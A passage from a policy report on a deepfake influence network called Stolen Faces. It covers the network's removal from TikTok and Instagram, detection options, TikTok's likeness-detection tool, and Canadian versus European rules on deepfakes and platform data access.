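Removal stops the accounts from gaining more plays. The network was posting about 100 videos a day. Its videos had averaged 6,900 plays each, and 82% of the plays were on TikTok. At those rates, a week of posting would eventually produce about 4 million TikTok plays. TikTok prevents roughly that many for each week the operators stay off the platform, and it could have prevented as many more by acting a week earlier.

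The operators also lost their followers, but this did them little harm because most of their audience had come through recommendations. They presumably still have their clips, scripts and software, so they mainly need new accounts. They built up 257 TikTok accounts in 89 days. If they started again on 13 November at the same pace, they would have as many by about 10 February 2027. They could return sooner if they had spare accounts ready, or if Meta did not remove their Instagram accounts.

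Other deceptive accounts have come back, or similar ones have replaced them. In 2025, Indicator reported on fake Telemundo accounts in March, 88 accounts with AI avatars of real journalists in August, and more than 50 videos about the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September. TikTok removed many of them after each report, yet Indicator then found 101 more fake news accounts. Different people may have run these accounts. But in the 2025 scam campaign, Lavigne and colleagues saw slightly altered versions of the same Carney deepfakes reappear over several days after Meta had supposedly removed them.

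A platform can make removed videos harder to repost by storing digital fingerprints of them and comparing new uploads with those fingerprints. An exact fingerprint no longer matches once someone changes the file, but software can also look for similar footage. Similarity matching suits the Stolen Faces videos because the operators left most of the picture unchanged. People also reuse footage legitimately, to quote or criticize it, so a match should lead to a review rather than automatic removal.

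People can go on believing a fake video's claims after it is removed. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) describes a fake in which Carney appeared to announce controversial rules for cars. The video had an AI label, fact-checkers debunked it and it was eventually removed, but influencers on TikTok kept repeating its claims.

TikTok could correct some of the false beliefs by telling people which of the network's videos they had watched. Facebook similarly let users check in December 2017 whether they had followed pages run by Russia's Internet Research Agency. A notice to everyone who watched the ultimatum story would reach the people who need the correction, but it would also remind them of the claim. There is no sign that TikTok has sent one.

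### Whether platforms could have acted sooner

Ordinary reports from users would probably have achieved much less than the McGill report did. In the experiment that PPC Land describes, users reported fake accounts, and five weeks later TikTok had removed about 7% of them and Instagram about 5%. At those rates, reporting the whole Stolen Faces network would have removed about 18 accounts on TikTok and two on Instagram. The accounts in the experiment sold engagement and didn't post deepfakes, so moderators might treat the two kinds differently.

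Serapio reports that technology experts warn social media companies can't police the volume of content their own apps help to generate. That volume is a good reason not to have people review every video, but software can narrow the search. Lavigne and colleagues gave the 2025 scam advertisements to Llava:7b, an AI model small enough to run on a home computer. It correctly identified 94% as political and 90% as showing politicians.

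The test doesn't show that the same model could have found Stolen Faces. Llava:7b was recognizing politicians and political subjects, not detecting altered videos, and most of the network's speakers weren't politicians. The model could still have picked out accounts that posted almost nothing but politics, and TikTok could then have compared their captions.

Mohit Rajhans, the media expert Serapio interviewed, doubts that the companies have much incentive to act. The technology behind the fakes also supports legitimate products that make money, so a company that restricts the fakes may damage those products.

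### TikTok's likeness detection tool

On 20 November, a week after the takedown, TikTok announced the worldwide launch of a tool that alerts public figures to deepfakes of themselves. CTV News links the launch to concern about disinformation before a series of European elections in 2027, and none of the coverage presents it as a response to *Stolen Faces*. Кратюк reports in *TikTok проти дейпфейків* that TikTok was already testing an optional version with American creators in July, before the network's first known video.

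Users of TikTok's AI detection tool first verify their identity through a certified outside service (Kitson, 2026, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*). TikTok then looks for AI-generated content that uses their likeness and notifies them when it finds any. They can report anything they didn't consent to. A notification therefore doesn't remove a video by itself, and TikTok still has to decide whether the video breaks its rules.

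Kitson mentions politicians and government officials as users of the tool, and CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) adds accounts with large followings. The number of followers TikTok requires will determine how many of the 226 people the researchers identified could use it. Cole Bennett, who has hundreds of thousands of followers, would have a good chance of qualifying, while a creator with 3,000 probably wouldn't. Satellifacts describes a gradual rollout, so even eligible people may have to wait.

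The tool's value against lip-sync deepfakes depends on whether it looks for the person before or after it checks that AI made or altered the video. It should recognize Hetherington easily, because most of the face in the fake is hers. Detecting the alteration is harder, since TikTok labelled only 4% of such videos in this network. If the tool alerted her only to videos that TikTok had already classed as AI-generated, it would miss most of them.

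Showing her every video that contained her face would avoid this problem. She would know immediately that she had never discussed Alberta's referendum. But she would also have to look through reposts, fan compilations and her own genuine clips. YouTube, which offers creators a similar tool, warns them that the results may include real footage of them.

The tool also covers only TikTok. The two best-documented thefts in the McGill report, Raven's reel of Hetherington and the six reels of Andrei Jikh, were on Instagram, so neither creator would have received an alert. A creator who signs up also has to trust an outside company with proof of her identity, which may be unwelcome to someone whose face has just been stolen. Кратюк notes that TikTok checks only creators who agree to it, and contrasts this with Meta's approach.

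Meta has faced criticism of its own deepfake rules. In September 2026 its Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board also made nine recommendations. Meta must follow the board's rulings on particular posts but can reject its recommendations. Rulings on single posts can clarify a rule, but they can't keep up with a network that posts 108 videos a day.

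### Canadian election law

When the network was active, Canada had no general federal law requiring platforms to find, label or remove political deepfakes. The Strong and Free Elections Act had become law in June, but its ban on deepfakes of political figures doesn't cover most of the network's videos.

The act's reach over the autumn's votes was also limited because it is a federal law, and none of the four votes was a Canadian federal election. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia run their own elections and referendums under provincial law, and the fourth vote was American.

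The ban would be hard to enforce even against a fake that it clearly covered. The Commissioner of Canada Elections, who investigates breaches of federal election law, would need to identify whoever made or posted it. The McGill researchers couldn't do that, and an operator in East or Southeast Asia would have little reason to fear a Canadian fine.

Since 2019, federal election law has required large platforms that sell political advertising to keep a public register of those advertisements around election time. The register shows who paid for an advertisement, but the Stolen Faces operators apparently relied on ordinary posts and free recommendations, which don't appear in it.

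A different law, which Parliament passed in 2024, comes closer to covering the network's conduct. It makes it a crime to use deception to influence Canadian politics at the direction of a foreign entity or in association with one. The offence extends to provincial votes and doesn't require a deepfake of a politician. But prosecutors would have to prove both the link to a foreign entity and the intent to influence. Someone testing video software for his own business wouldn't commit the offence just by being in Vietnam or China.

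### The Safe Social Media Act

The Safe Social Media Act could impose broader duties on platforms, but it was still before a parliamentary committee in mid-November, according to Serapio. It therefore had no effect on how TikTok or Meta handled the network. The committee could still amend the bill before further votes, so its requirements weren't final.

Whether it would help in a case like this depends largely on which harms the final version covers. The federal government's previous attempt to regulate social media, the Online Harms Act of 2024, listed seven kinds of harmful content. They included hatred, incitement to violence, the bullying of children and sexual images shared without consent, whether real or deepfaked. The list didn't include political falsehoods, so the bill wouldn't have covered Raven's reel about job losses and tariffs. It died in January 2025, when Parliament's session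 ended.

Political falsehoods were left out because a regulator that could order their removal would have to decide what was true in disputes such as the one over the collapsed trade talks, and because the Supreme Court has already struck down a broad ban on false news.

A law could avoid that difficulty by focusing on how the accounts behave. It could require large platforms to look for groups of accounts that hide a common operator, and to publish the size and presumed origin of the groups they remove. The regulator would check whether the platform had done both, without having to decide whether Canada's economy was collapsing.

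This approach risks penalizing honest users. People who criticize an employer or a foreign government, for example, have good reasons to hide their names or run more than one account. Political campaign volunteers may also post identical text. A duty to act against coordination would need a way to distinguish these users from one operator posing as hundreds of people, and a quick appeal for anyone a platform misjudges.

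### The federal unit that exposes foreign campaigns

The federal government has also given more money to a unit of Global Affairs Canada that exposes foreign disinformation, Serapio reports. This description fits Rapid Response Mechanism Canada (RRM Canada). The G7 countries set up the mechanism at their 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects second Spamouflage campaign* (2025).

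The unit works mainly by publishing what it finds about suspicious activity and, when the evidence is good enough, naming the government it considers responsible. In 2023 it described hundreds of bot-like accounts on X, YouTube and Facebook that sent members of Parliament false accusations, according to RRM Canada's report on the 2024 campaign. In March 2025 it reported another campaign, which targeted Chinese-language commentators in Canada and their families.

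RRM Canada might learn who paid for the Stolen Faces accounts, or that no government did, because the federal government can draw on intelligence agencies and allied countries that university researchers can't consult. But it can't order TikTok or Instagram to take anything down. It deals with foreign interference, so a commercial operator without a political client might not be its responsibility.

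Official exposure has drawbacks too. A government that announces foreign interference during a tense election can look as if it is helping one side, and the Stolen Faces videos alternately criticized and praised Carney. An independent university is less likely to be suspected of self-interest when it describes such a network. If the two worked together, outside researchers could publish the evidence they can show while the government checked the network's origin. Rajhans calls for governments and social media companies to cooperate more closely and share more information. He also wants "surveillance technology" to help find the people responsible, which would be harder to reconcile with other users' privacy.

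### How European rules differ

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake in the course of professional activity to disclose that the content is artificial. The requirement took effect five days before the network's first known video. Obvious satire and fiction need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work. Unlike Canada's election law, the duty applies whether or not the person in the video is a politician, so it would cover a fake of Hetherington or Jikh that reached Europeans.

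The duty falls on whoever makes the deepfake, though. The Stolen Faces operators had already ignored an equivalent rule on TikTok, so they would probably have ignored the European one too. Europe would also have to find them before it could fine them up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide revenue if that is higher.

Another part of Article 50 may be more useful because it applies to companies that can be found. It requires firms that supply AI tools to build in a mark that other software can read. Tools are exempt if they assist with ordinary editing or don't substantially change the material or its meaning. A lip-sync program changes the meaning of a video even when it alters only the mouth, so its maker would struggle to use that exemption. Meta's exemption for minor AI edits is less clear on this point.

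Canadians could benefit from the European marks. A company that sells the same program everywhere may mark all its output, in which case TikTok could label the videos in Canada too. The operators could remove the marks or switch to freely available software that doesn't add them.

The Digital Services Act, a separate European law, requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, including TikTok and Instagram, to regularly assess the risks their services pose to public debate and elections and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The law lists marking deepfakes prominently as one possible step. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue.

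| | Canada, November 2026 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes of ordinary creators | No general federal disclosure duty | Makers must disclose them |
| Marks in AI tools' output | No general duty | Suppliers must add them |
| Risks to public debate | No general duty on platforms to assess them | The largest platforms must assess and reduce them |
| Reasons for removing a post | Mostly the platform's choice | Platforms must give them |
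| Researchers' access to internal data | Mostly the platform's choice | Approved researchers can request it |

European platforms must also send their reasons for removals to a public database. The entries include the kind of rule the platform applied but leave out personal details, so an outsider might not be able to identify the Stolen Faces accounts. Canadians have no comparable source for TikTok's November takedown.

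Europe's stronger laws haven't guaranteed that platforms comply. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data.

### Researchers' access to data

Canadian researchers have made the same complaint since at least 2024. Better access might have revealed the Stolen Faces network sooner. Raven's reel appeared 11 weeks after the earliest known videos, and by then the network had posted most of its output.

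Meta's Content Library, a research tool for approved academics, has left out posts from Instagram's smaller personal accounts. This protects people who never expected a wide audience, but it could hide a network like this one, whose accounts had few followers. A limit based on plays instead of followers would protect most private users and still include such a network.

Privacy is the most serious objection to sharing more. In 2014 and 2015, the academic Aleksandr Kogan used a Facebook personality quiz to collect information on as many as 87 million people, and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Most of those people had never taken the quiz but were friends of people who had.

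But the unanswered questions about Stolen Faces require very different amounts of personal information:

| Question | Data needed | Risk to users' privacy |
|---|---|---|
| How many plays came from Canada? | A total for each country | Very low |
| How many people watched? | A count of different viewers | Very low |
| Why did TikTok label some videos? | The reason for each label | Very low |
| Did the same people run the accounts? | Shared devices and login addresses | Moderate, because an innocent account could be included |
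| Did the videos change anyone's beliefs? | Viewing histories and survey answers | High without the viewers' consent |

TikTok could publish answers to the first three without identifying any viewers. For the fourth, it could replace each device and address with a random code, so that researchers could see which accounts shared a phone without learning whose phone it was. The fifth needs volunteers, such as the TikTok users whom CEPREMAP asked to donate their histories.

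Companies also worry that published details would help operators avoid detection, which is a good reason to keep some of them confidential. An operator who learned that shared typos had exposed his accounts could vary his captions, though *Stolen Faces* has already published that detail. He would learn almost nothing useful from the number of Canadian viewers.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size, although the same legal duty could be a burden for small forums. Some critics also fear that governments would use research programmes to put pressure on lawful speech. That danger would be smaller if an independent body approved the researchers and ministers had no part in choosing the subjects.

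Other researchers also need access to the videos after a takedown so that they can check the McGill group's count. Starting in 2018, Twitter published archives of posts from influence operations it had removed, with some account names disguised. A public archive of the Stolen Faces videos would recirculate the creators' stolen faces, so TikTok and Meta would do better to keep copies that approved researchers could examine but not download.
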